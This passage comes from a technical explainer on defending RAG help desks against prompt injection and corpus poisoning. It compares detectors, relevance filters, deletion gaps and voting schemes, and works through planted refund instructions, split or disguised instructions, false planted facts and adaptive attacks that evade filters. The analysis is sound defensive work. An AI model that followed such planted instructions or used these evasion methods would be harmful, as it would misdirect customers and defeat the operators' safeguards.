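A 35-billion-parameter model wrote 5,233 such pairs for training and testing. In the attacks, the hostile text was only in the retrieved passage. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family then labelled every pair without access to the first model's labels, and its labels matched 95% of them. Rai trained the detector on 3,835 of the pairs with matching labels and tested it on 659 others, of which 311 were attacks, 342 were safe and six were borderline.

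To find out which input mattered, Rai repeated the test with one of them blanked out or swapped.

| What the detector read | Attacks caught | Safe texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Query and retrieved text | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Query only | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieved text only | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| Retrieved text with another record's query | 99.0% | 8.5% |

The query alone was useless for detecting attacks, as expected when every query is harmless. The retrieved text alone worked almost as well as the text and query together. Adding the right query helped the detector catch about two more attacks out of 311 and avoid about four false alarms out of 342, but differences that small could be due to chance. Rai also blanked out the query for a detector that had been trained to expect one, so a detector trained only on retrieved text might do as well as one that reads both.

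The wrong query had a clearer effect, raising the number of false alarms from about nine to about 29. This shows that the detector uses the query. But a retriever that must return five chunks will return five even if only two are relevant, so loosely related chunks from the company's own manuals could look suspicious to the detector because they don't fit the question.

### One sentence in two settings

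Rai also built 120 matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence, which is legitimate documentation in one and hijacks the assistant in the other. A detector passes a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

Rai's detector got 75% of the pairs right. The Protect AI classifier, which read only the retrieved text, got 54% right, and a list of attack patterns got 17.5% right. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard got 9% right because it flagged most of the safe halves along with the hostile ones.

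Rai calls this the most direct evidence for reading the query and the text together. But the two halves of each pair differ in the text around the sentence, and the other classifiers could read that text too. Some of the 21-point lead over Protect AI's classifier probably comes from training Rai's detector on examples from the same generator. A fairer test would run the detector on the 120 pairs with the query blanked out, but Rai did that only for the 659 records.

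The labels used for scoring are also uncertain. Rai scored all 120 pairs by the first model's labels, but the larger model disagreed with labels in roughly half of them.

The main results have similar limits. The training and test data came from the same generator, which reused attack templates in both, and nobody tried to write attacks against this detector. On an outside test of 300 false passages that contained no instructions, the detector caught 0.7%, down from 14.3% before training. Rai treats such passages as outside the detector's purpose, which is to find instructions that conflict with the query.

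The detector is also slow because it writes its explanation before the label. One check takes 293 to 404 milliseconds, depending on the software that runs the model, so checking five chunks in turn would add 1.5 to 2 seconds to every answer. Large batches reduce the average to 37 milliseconds per check, but the help desk would need enough simultaneous customers to fill them.

### When more context makes a filter worse

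Giving a classifier the user's request doesn't automatically improve it. Liu tested this with Sheltron, a small detector that accepts a trusted "user goal" alongside the text it checks. Adding the request raised its false positive rate from 4.4% to 69.7% on simulated customer-service records. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 65.4%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model had probably not learned to use the request.

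Liu also gave the user's request to two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At 1% false alarms, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in two simulated agent settings. The best dedicated detector caught 82% in one setting and 100% in the other without seeing the request. Its developers had trained it on text like an agent's tool outputs, which seems to have mattered more than seeing the request.

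Retrieved text can also distort a check on the query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025; first posted as *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*) studied five guard models, which are language models that label text safe or unsafe. Each model received 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages retrieved for each query.

The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 3% for the steadiest model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. One passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more made little difference. Even randomly chosen passages had an effect.

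Harmless text seems to push guard models towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries, most of the changed verdicts corrected false alarms. Telling the models to ignore the passages somewhat reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five models it raised the share that went from right to wrong. Extra reasoning, tested on one model, helped only slightly.

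These models were checking for harmful requests, not planted instructions, so the percentages don't carry over to a chunk filter. The finding still suggests keeping the two filters separate. The help desk's query filter should read only the query, so that five pages about routers can't make a harmful request seem harmless. The chunk filter can read the query as background if its developers trained and tested it with the query included.

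### What false alarms cost

The last column below applies the earlier five-chunk formula to the false positive rates in Rai's test, again assuming that the errors are independent.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Safe texts wrongly flagged | Queries that lose at least one good chunk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 12% |
| Rai's detector without the query | 98.7% | 3.8% | 18% |
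| Protect AI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 30% |
| Pattern list | 68.8% | 12.9% | 50% |
| First version of Prompt Guard | 90.0% | 69.0% | over 99% |

Prompt Guard, which doesn't read the query, flagged 69% of safe texts, while Rai's own detector flagged only 3.8% when run without the query. Rai attributes Prompt Guard's high rate to the missing query, but neither detector had the query in these tests, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as training.

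Treating errors as independent is only a rough assumption, because chunks retrieved for the same query tend to resemble each other. If a filter flags one list of repair steps, it may flag the other four. In Liu's tests, the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of harmless tool outputs. The formula predicts that this would affect about 74% of tasks, but it affected 54%, partly because some tasks had more outputs than others. When errors cluster, the total number of lost chunks stays the same, but fewer customers lose a chunk and those who do may lose several.

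More recent models still flag harmless text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on web pages, and GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of the harmless ones. A trained detector with only 0.8 billion parameters flagged 1.4% to 7.4%, depending on the page format. It also beat every prompted general model on F1, a score that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

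Suppose one chunk in 10,000 is malicious. Rai's detector would almost certainly catch it, but would also flag about 260 of the 9,999 harmless chunks. The share of its flags that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.994) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.994 + 0.9999 × 0.026) ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. A staff member who reviewed the flagged chunks would read about 260 harmless ones for each attack.

The real rate of attacks could be lower. Khodayari and colleagues found one affected page for every 124,000 addresses in their crawl, which would mean about 3,200 false alarms for each attack. But their search could find only familiar phrases, and one determined attacker can change the rate at a single company.

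Planted chunks can also be much more common among retrieved chunks than in the corpus. The help desk retrieves 5,000 chunks a day, and ten of them, or one in 500, are the planted refund ticket. The detector would then raise about ten correct flags and 130 false ones a day, so about 7% would be correct. All ten correct flags would be for the same ticket, which makes it easier to notice in a log.

Even 7% is far too low for automatic deletion. A help desk that permanently deleted every flagged chunk would lose about 2.6% of its harmless text, or some 310 of its 12,000 chunks, to remove one ticket. The losses would be heaviest in text full of instructions, which is what people need from a router manual.

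If one chunk in 10,000 is malicious, a filter needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct. A rate that low is hard to measure. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,872 harmless outputs in Liu's two simulated settings, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need to test about 30,000 harmless chunks without a false alarm, more than twice as many as it has.

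A flag works better as a reason to check the chunk again. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes monitors that use little compute and send suspicious text to a slower second check. Suppose that check catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless chunks. The 260 false alarms fall to two or three, and about a quarter of the confirmed flags are correct, which leaves few enough for a person to review. This estimate depends on the two checks making different mistakes, which is doubtful if both are classifiers trained on similar data.

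Better training examples can also cut false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless conversations and harmless text formatted like an attack to the training data for monitors of six open models. On applications the monitors had seen in training, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% for conversations without an attack, and from 92–98% to 3–16% for the harmless look-alikes. These reductions are far larger than the one Rai got from adding the query, although the monitors started from much worse rates. The help desk's own manuals contain plenty of suitable examples.

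Removing only the flagged passage can still delete useful text. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a user asks an assistant to copy the ingredients of a cookie recipe to a shopping list. The filter wrongly removes harmless text from the recipe file, which is full of instructions such as "preheat oven".

### Selecting relevant text instead of detecting attacks

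*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the parts of the retrieved text that best match the query and drops the rest, without trying to recognise attacks. In the paper's example, a user asks who designed a building, and the retrieved text contains an order to write a shoe advert. The method drops the order along with the other sentences that are irrelevant to the question.

MINE first splits the text into spans of one or more sentences and turns the query and each span into a vector. It then looks for the set of spans C with the highest score:

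score(C) = MI(q, C) − α × Var(C)

MI(q, C) = −½ log(1 − sim(q, C)²)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the query and the average vector of the set. MI estimates mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The estimate rises from about 0.05 at a similarity of 0.3 to 0.51 at 0.8. Var is the average squared distance of the spans from their average vector, so an outlier in the set increases the penalty. Phan and colleagues set α, the weight of this penalty, to 0.4.

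A text with n spans has 2^n possible sets, too many to try. MINE instead starts every span at the same weight, then adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to raise the score. It keeps the five spans with the highest weights from a short text, or 40 from a long one.

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions about short texts, using five fixed styles of attack and Llama 3.1 70B as the answering model. Compared with no defence, MINE reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to 0.6% and raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 92%. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed, from 92.5% to 92.2%. The penalty for outliers provided much of the protection. With a smaller Llama model, attacks succeeded in 12.0% of cases without the penalty and 0.5% with it.

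A false alarm does little harm in this test because each question has a short answer, usually in one sentence. But if a router repair has eight steps, a limit of five spans could remove three of them. MINE also puts the most relevant span first, which could put the steps in the wrong order. When Phan and colleagues adapted MINE for AI agents, they kept the original order, and the help desk would have to do the same. They also warn that the method may split code and tables badly, which matters for tickets that contain configuration files.

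### Can't an attacker write relevant text?

Attackers can make a planted chunk relevant to the query, and in a RAG system they usually have to, because otherwise the retriever would not return it. A chunk's overall relevance is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. MINE has a better chance against such chunks because it works on spans within them, and the attacker's command may be off topic even if the surrounding text is relevant.

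Phan and colleagues tested this objection with an attacker who knew the method and all its settings. The attacker wrapped the command in text on the document's subject, made the two a single span so that MINE couldn't separate them, and planted one such span near each end of the document. With MINE, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of cases on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, which averaged about 4,000 words. Without a defence, they succeeded in 90% and 99%. On long texts, only 65% of answers were correct with MINE.

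So relevance still gave some protection against a well-informed attacker, but much less on long texts. Five 300-word chunks fall between the two lengths.

The router ticket may be harder still. It contains a planted instruction for AI assistants to send refund requests to an outside address, and the customer has asked how to get a refund. Because the instruction and the question are both about refunds, a relevance filter could rank the planted sentence first. Rai's detector might do better, since it looks for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but sending a refund request somewhere doesn't obviously conflict with wanting a refund. The suspicious part is the outside address, which the system can check against the company's published terms.

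A very close match to the query can count against a page. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) give each search result a risk score based on its relevance, the likelihood that it contains an instruction, and signs that somebody wrote it to rank highly, such as a title stuffed with search terms. Relevance also affects how much the other two signals count. Pages that score above a threshold stay out of the prompt, and lower-ranked results replace them.

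Researchers planted instructions in pages built to match 300 scientific claims. With a keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten in 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it. The filter wrongly withheld about 0.6% of harmless results. At that rate, about 3% of queries would lose one of five good chunks, and another chunk would replace it. Ranking quality on clean data barely changed.

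This supports combining relevance with other signals, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether results improve when relevance changes the weight of those signals. They also measured only whether a page reached the prompt, not whether a model followed it. In a small follow-up with two other models, they confirmed no successful attacks, even without the filter.

The attacks used page designs that the filter had seen in training, and no attacker adapted to the filter. Instructions were hardest to stop when they were worded as questions or ordinary conversation, both of which are common in support tickets. In one set-up, around half of these instructions still reached the top ten.

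## Should chunks be checked when they are indexed or when they are retrieved?

A filter that reads the query can run only after a customer asks a question. The rest of the chunk check needs only the text and its source, so the help desk could run it when a ticket enters the corpus, perhaps months before anyone asks about refunds. Mu and colleagues recommend filtering at indexing and at retrieval, as well as when the system processes the query.

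### What the system knows at each point

During ingestion, the software still has the original ticket or web page, so it can check which text was hidden from readers, who wrote each part and what surrounds a suspicious sentence. No customer is waiting, so a slow model can check every chunk, and staff can review the doubtful ones later.

Ingestion is also a good time to compare documents with each other. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each document to the ten most similar ones, keeps only the unusually strong links, and flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. An attacker who plants five similar texts for one question, as in PoisonedRAG, tends to create such a group. In one collection, removing the flagged documents cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%.

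The method also flagged about 48,000 harmless documents, roughly 1.8% of those in a collection of 2.68 million. Removing them hardly affected the answers, because other documents contained the same information. Removing harmless tickets could do more damage at a help desk, where one old ticket may contain the only fix for a rare fault. When attackers knew the method and wrote planted texts that differed from each other, it missed 96% of them. A single planted ticket would not form a group for the method to detect.

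A check at retrieval can take the query into account and use the newest version of the detector. Retrieval is also the only chance to check text that never went through ingestion, such as live web results, records that an agent opens with a tool, and files that users upload.

Published tests can exaggerate how well retrieval-time filters work. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the question and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions, but the RAGuard filter missed 76% of them instead of 19%. RAGuard measures each chunk's similarity to the query and compares how predictable the chunk's two halves are. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used planted texts containing the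 target question. A company should therefore test a retrieval filter on attacks that don't repeat the target question.

### How splitting changes the verdict

Suppose the help desk cuts long tickets every 300 words. A 25-word instruction planted at a random position then has an 8% chance of being split across two chunks. A detector may flag neither half, but the answering model may not follow the instruction unless the retriever returns both. An attacker can also split an instruction across several chunks deliberately.

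Overlapping chunks mostly solve this problem. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) describes a common setting in which each chunk starts three quarters of a chunk length after the previous one. With 300-word chunks, each chunk repeats the last 75 words of the one before, so any sentence of up to 75 words appears whole in at least one chunk.

The drawback of overlapping chunks is that they duplicate text. A 1,500-word document produces seven chunks instead of five, and 30% of its text is in the index twice. If the planted sentence is in a repeated part, two chunks contain it. Either can rank in the top five, and deleting one leaves the other in the index.

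Splitting can also make harmless text look hostile. For example, a staff guide might have a section headed "Report messages like these" over a page of prompt injection examples. A chunk from the middle of that page would contain only commands to an AI assistant. A detector that reads the whole section might recognise the commands as training material, but it can't do so from the chunk alone. Storing the document's title and section heading with each chunk restores some of the context.

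Even a scan of the whole document usually works on pieces, because many detectors accept only a few hundred words at a time. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to cut the text into overlapping windows (for example, 512 tokens long and starting every 256 tokens), score each one and use the highest score for the whole text. These windows rarely begin and end where the chunks do, so a document scan and a chunk scan score the same sentence with different text around it. That text affects a classifier's score, so either scan may flag something the other misses.

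Taking the highest score also makes long documents more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the same formula as for five chunks, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows has an 18% chance of flagging a harmless manual with 20 windows. The flag should apply only to the passage that caused it, so that the whole manual isn't rejected because of one false positive.

The help desk can first scan the document to find hidden text and understand the context, then scan each chunk exactly as the index will store it. The second scan covers the text that the answering model will receive.

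### 12,000 checks once or 10,000 a day

Suppose the help desk's traffic doubles to 2,000 queries a day. At five chunks per query, checking at retrieval takes 10,000 checks a day, while scanning the whole corpus once takes 12,000. The table uses the price of Pai's system, about $0.01 per document, and the 50 to 200 milliseconds that a small classifier takes per chunk.

| | At ingestion | At retrieval |
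|---|---:|---:|
| Number of checks | 12,000 once, plus new chunks | 10,000 a day |
| Cost with Pai's system | $120 once | $100 a day |
| Time with a small classifier | 10 to 40 minutes in total | 0.25 to 1 second per answer |

Within two days, checking at retrieval has cost more than scanning everything, and after 30 days it has cost $3,000.

Checking chunks at retrieval can take less computation when a corpus is large and rarely searched. At 100 milliseconds each, scanning the 2.68 million texts in the PoisonedRAG experiment would take about three days. At 10,000 chunks a day, the help desk would take 268 days to retrieve that many. Slower detectors may be unusable at this scale. Jin and colleagues could not run one of them, DataSentinel, over their three largest collections in a reasonable time.

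Checking chunks at retrieval adds a delay that depends heavily on the filter. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 0.4 milliseconds per query for a duplicate search and 7.3 seconds for a filter that looks for contradictions between chunks. Different teams can get very different times for the same method. Jin and colleagues measured 163 seconds per question with the ReliabilityRAG filter, against 8 seconds with an ordinary retriever. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), the paper that introduced the filter, reports an added delay of less than a second. A company would have to time a filter on its own system.

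### Reusing a verdict

The help desk can avoid most repeated checks by saving each verdict with the detector's version and a hash of the chunk, which is a short code that changes when the text changes. At retrieval, the software reuses the verdict if the hash and version still match, and otherwise checks the chunk again.

*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar record of hashes and document versions to decide whether a system can reuse a whole answer.

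Some results can't be saved this way. If a filter uses the query as input, its result for the same chunk may change with the next customer's query. The software also has to look up permissions for each query, because a user can lose access to a document whose text hasn't changed.

For very large collections, the system can compromise by checking each chunk the first time a query retrieves it and saving the verdict for later queries. The company then pays to check only the chunks that people need, but the first customer to need a chunk has to wait for the check.

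When the company updates its detector, the old verdicts are out of date. Rescanning 12,000 chunks with a small classifier takes less than an hour. The help desk can start with the chunks retrieved most often and, until the scan finishes, check any chunk not yet rescanned when it is retrieved. It should rescan the original documents if the update also changed the cleaning step.

A new detector needs a trial before it removes anything. Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold of one offline detector to flag 1% of harmless documents, but it flagged 10.3% in their tests. At that rate, it would flag more than 1,200 of the help desk's chunks instead of about 120.

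### One classifier, two positions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested a classifier on new uploads and on retrieved passages. Their attack makes a RAG system refuse to answer ordinary questions. The planted document presents the subject of the question as dangerous or legally restricted, and a model trained to refuse risky requests may then decline to answer, even though the document contains no instructions. The attacker uses another model to prepare one document per question and needs no access to the target system.

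The classifier was the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. At upload, it screened only new documents, and the system did not index the ones it flagged. At retrieval, it screened every passage before the model read it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 refused questions it had answered without the attack.

| Question set | No filter | New uploads screened | Retrieved passages screened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
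| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 83.1% |

Screening uploads noticeably reduced the new attack's success only on HotpotQA. Across all nine models and three question sets, the attack's average success rate fell from 66% to 62%. On HotpotQA, the same screen cut the success rate of an older attack, which hides an order to refuse in a safety warning, from between 82% and 99%, depending on the model, to 7% or less. The classifier looks for instructions, so it catches the older attack but mostly misses the new one, whether it screens chunks at indexing or at retrieval.

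Screening retrieved passages gave worse results than screening uploads on all three question sets, and slightly worse results than no filter on two of them. Each set had only 200 questions, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter sometimes removed legitimate passages and kept the planted one, which left the model with less evidence for an answer.

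This is plausible because, in tests by Jin and colleagues, Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 36% of the documents in Natural Questions and 58% of those in HotpotQA. At those rates, it would remove one or two of the four harmless passages retrieved with a planted one.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that checking documents at upload is better. The upload screen didn't check existing documents, while the retrieval filter could remove them. If the upload screen had covered the whole collection, it would have removed many legitimate documents too.

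### Filling the gaps from the top 100

A retrieval filter does less damage if other results replace the ones it removes. SearchInject, the filter by Zhou and colleagues, scores the 100 highest-ranked results for each query and keeps the first ten that pass, in their original order.

Zhou and colleagues tried it with three search methods. The table shows NDCG@10, which they measured on a clean copy of the collection. This ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are near the top.

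| Search method | Planted page in top ten, no filter | Planted page in top ten, with filter | Clean ranking score, no filter | Clean ranking score, with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 |

Latent semantic analysis is an older way of matching texts by meaning. None of the three methods uses a modern embedding model like the help desk's, so the percentages may not carry over.

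The filter's false positive rate was about 0.6%, slightly above the 0.5% limit that Zhou and colleagues had used to set its threshold. They warn that a low average can hide repeated errors against one publisher. At the help desk, the filter might keep rejecting replies by one technician who writes in short commands.

Their results also suggest what a filter gains by running after the query arrives. The part of the risk score that detects instructions depends only on the page, so a company could calculate it at ingestion. Used alone, it left the planted page in the top ten in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the full score. Signs of search manipulation did just as well alone, at 14%, but lowered the clean ranking score by 0.111 instead of 0.001. Zhou and colleagues did not set these versions to the same false positive rate, so the thresholds may explain part of the differences.

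Replacing rejected chunks risks bringing in a planted page from below tenth place, but it is easy to adopt. The help desk could retrieve 20 chunks, look up their saved verdicts and give the model the first five that pass.

### Removing a bad ticket

After staff delete the planted ticket from the ticketing software, its chunks and vectors can stay in the index, where the assistant can keep retrieving them.

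Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"), demonstrated this with an invented refund policy. An unapproved edit changed the refund period from 30 days to 180 and entered the corpus. All five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version after Eric withdrew the edit, but none did after Eric rebuilt the corpus. The test system did not rebuild automatically, so this shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

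Hosted services have similar gaps. Customers of Amazon's RAG service must start a new sync after they remove a file, according to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. AWS's *Delete documents from a knowledge base directly* warns that if they delete a document from the index but leave the file in storage, the next sync can bring it back. The help desk's nightly job could restore the planted ticket in the same way.

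Microsoft's indexer for Azure Storage doesn't track deleted files unless the operator sets this up. *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* says to do so before the first run. If the operator sets it up later, documents that were already deleted stay in the index, and Microsoft suggests building a new one.

Chunks can also remain in the index after the software detects that a file has been deleted. Cherny (2024), in *Azure AI Search native soft delete doesn't work when chunk skill added*, reported that the indexer recognised a deleted file but left its chunks in place. This probably happened because each chunk's identifier had an ending such as "pages_0" and no longer matched the file's. Microsoft may have fixed this since, but the case shows why every chunk needs a record of the document it came from.

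Deleting records with the right identifiers reliably removes them from search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector databases in 270 trials, and none appeared in the top 40 results afterwards. With three of the databases, they waited at least two to five seconds for the deletion to take effect.

Deleted data may still be on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 500 deleted vectors from the raw files of one database, ChromaDB. An ordinary search can't return these vectors, so they are mainly a privacy problem. But if the company restores a backup from before the deletion, the planted ticket becomes searchable again.

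Saved answers are easier to overlook. Some systems store each answer and give it to later users whose queries are similar enough. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) says this method is in use on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The stored answer goes directly to the user, so a chunk filter has nothing to check. Customers could keep receiving the outside refund address after every chunk of the ticket has been deleted.

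Shah measured how often stored answers go wrong when numbers in the source documents change. With a simple cache, 35% of all queries in one dataset and 51.5% in another received a wrong stored answer. Shah's system reuses an answer only under four conditions:

- The new query is similar to the old one.
- Both queries retrieve mostly the same chunks.
- The chunks they share have not changed version.
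- At least 60% of the answer's main words appear in the newly retrieved chunks.

Wrong stored answers fell to 0% and 1.5%, but the system reused an answer for only 0.5% and 2% of queries, so the cache saved almost no work.

These conditions might still let the bad refund answer through. The version check covers only chunks that both queries retrieved, and the deleted ticket is no longer among them. An answer with one wrong address can also share far more than 60% of its words with legitimate chunks about refunds. The help desk should instead use its log to find and delete every stored answer that used the ticket.

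Afterwards, a staff member can ask the refund question again and look at the retrieved chunks. Checking the answer alone is not enough, because the model may ignore the planted sentence once and follow it the next time.

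## Which attacks pass when each chunk is checked on its own?

Most of the checks described so far judge one chunk at a time. They work best when a chunk contains something visibly wrong, such as an order addressed to an AI assistant. Some attacks leave no such sign in any single chunk, and others disguise it so that the particular detector in use misses it.

| Cause of failure | What the detector reads | What could reveal the attack |
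|---|---|---|
| Instruction split across chunks | Harmless fragments | Reading the chunks together |
| Suggestion worded as ordinary advice | Normal forum or ticket text | Comparison with the company's own terms |
| False statement with no instruction | A fluent, plausible claim | Knowing the right answer, or finding chunks that disagree |
| Many planted chunks that agree | Several claims that seem to confirm each other | Checking whether they share a source |
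| Text tuned against the detector | Text that scores as safe | A different kind of check |

### Split instructions and quiet suggestions

An attacker can split a harmful instruction between two tickets. Neither ticket alone tells the assistant to do anything harmful, so a detector can correctly pass both. The answering model then reads both tickets in the same prompt and may combine the two parts of the instruction.

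Splitting the attack across two tickets reaches fewer customers, because the retriever has to return both. If the help desk gets twenty refund queries a day, a single planted ticket that ranks for half of them reaches ten customers. If two tickets each rank for half, independently, both appear in only about five prompts a day.

Running the detector on all five chunks together could catch the combination. But five chunks contain about 1,500 words, more than many classifiers accept at once, and harmless text around an instruction tends to lower its score. A language model is better suited to the job, but it adds another call while the customer waits. The help desk can't save these verdicts as it does for single chunks, because each query can retrieve a different set.

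Suggestions are harder to catch because the chunk already contains the whole suggestion. A forum post might say that most people get their refund faster by writing to a certain address. The post gives no order and never mentions AI, and neither did the implicit instructions that got past all three layers of Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot. A detector strict enough to flag the post would also flag thousands of honest tips. The company could check the address against its published refund terms, but those terms may not help if a post recommends a dishonest repair shop.

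### False statements that contain no instruction

An instruction detector has even less to find in a forum post that only states the wrong refund address. Rai's detector caught 0.7% of false passages of this kind. A checker would need the right address to recognise the post as an attack.

Most research on these attacks goes back to PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first posted in February 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They avoided injecting instructions partly because earlier studies had shown that detectors could find them with few false alarms.

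A planted text has to rank in the top-k for the target question and lead the model to the wrong answer even when the model reads nothing else. A text that works alone is more likely to work alongside legitimate chunks. The two requirements can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but support no answer.

PoisonedRAG used five planted texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one and still reports better results than earlier attacks. But both methods require the attacker to choose the question in advance.

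### An attacker who doesn't know the question

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) removed that advantage. Its attacker doesn't know what users will ask, which other documents are in the corpus, or which search software and language model the system uses. The attacker writes a false version of a genuine document, improves it by testing it on other models, and gets that one false document into the corpus.

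The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using real questions that were not used to write the planted documents. The system retrieved five documents per question, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers. The table covers attacks on one chosen fact. The paper's success rates count only the trials in which the system retrieved the planted document, so the last column is the product of the other two.

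| Collection | Planted document retrieved | False answer once retrieved | False answer overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical research | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| World events | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

When one document had to falsify many facts, the overall success rate was only 16% to 19%. Changing one refund address is therefore much easier for an attacker than corrupting a whole manual.

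GPT-4o mini caught only 2.6% of the planted medical documents when it checked each document separately for attempts to manipulate a RAG system. A stronger model might do better, but it would still need to tell false medical claims from true ones. Paraphrasing each document before the answering model read it lowered the attack's success rate only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because a good paraphrase preserves the false claim.

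Retrieving more documents didn't help either. With 20 medical documents instead of five, the system retrieved the planted document more often, in 95.1% of trials. When it had that document, the model gave the false answer less often, 62.8% of the time, so the overall rate of false answers stayed at about 60%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of correct documents in the corpus. With five correct documents and one planted document, the model still gave the false answer in 63.0% of the cases where it received the planted one. Evidently, a model that reads all the passages in one prompt doesn't choose an answer by counting how many passages support it.

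The researchers also tried two examples on a version of GPT-5 after adding a fake news site to its possible sources. In one, the model dismissed a correct Reuters report as an early account that later information had replaced. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

### Comparing the retrieved chunks

An attacker can plant several texts that support the same false answer. Each text looks plausible when checked separately, but together they seem to confirm the answer. In the MIRAGE tests, raising the number of planted documents from one to five increased the attack's success rate after retrieval from 78.3% to 90.2%.

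A set-level check inspects all the retrieved chunks together. The simplest version compares every pair, which takes ten comparisons for five chunks. It can first look for near-copies by measuring the distances between the chunks' vectors. A language model can then extract each chunk's answer to the query and mark the pairs that disagree.

Near-copies are weak evidence of an attack, since customers reporting the same fault write similar tickets. Disagreement between chunks is more useful, but it doesn't show which chunk is wrong. A ticket from before a policy change may contradict the current refund terms with no attacker involved. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing between conflicting answers.

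### Answering from each chunk separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, choose by a kind of vote. Their system, RobustRAG, has a version for short answers that works in four steps:

1. The model answers the query from each chunk separately, or says "I don't know" if that chunk doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
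3. It discards the keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without reading the chunks again.

Repeating a word 50 times in a planted chunk doesn't help an attacker, because each chunk's answer adds at most one to a keyword's count. A planted command can affect only the answer from its own chunk, so the method works against instructions as well as false statements. If an attacker splits an instruction across several chunks, the method also keeps the parts in separate prompts.

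For long answers, another version combines the model's predictions token by token. For each chunk, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across chunks. No chunk can add more than 1 to any token's total.

In the keyword version, a keyword must appear in at least μ answers, where

μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the operator sets α and β. Suppose the help desk sets α to 0.5 and β to 3, and a customer asks where to send a refund request. The table shows the address the model finds in each chunk, first with one planted chunk and then with three.

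| Chunk | One planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official address | Official address |
| 2 | Official address | Official address |
| 3 | Official address | Outside address (planted) |
| 4 | No address | Outside address (planted) |
| 5 | Outside address (planted) | Outside address (planted) |
| Threshold μ | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Addresses kept | Official (3 answers) | Outside (3 answers) |

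If an attacker plants one chunk, the attacker's address appears in only one answer, and the software discards it. If the attacker plants three, the official address appears in only two answers, which is below the threshold, so the final prompt contains only the attacker's address. The vote then does more harm than ordinary RAG, where the model would have read both addresses.

The settings also depend on the number of chunks. Xiang and colleagues used an α of 0.2 for short answers from ten passages, which gives a threshold of 2 if all ten produce an answer. At the help desk with one planted chunk, the same α would give a threshold of 0.8, so an address that appeared in only one answer would survive.

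### How large must the majority be?

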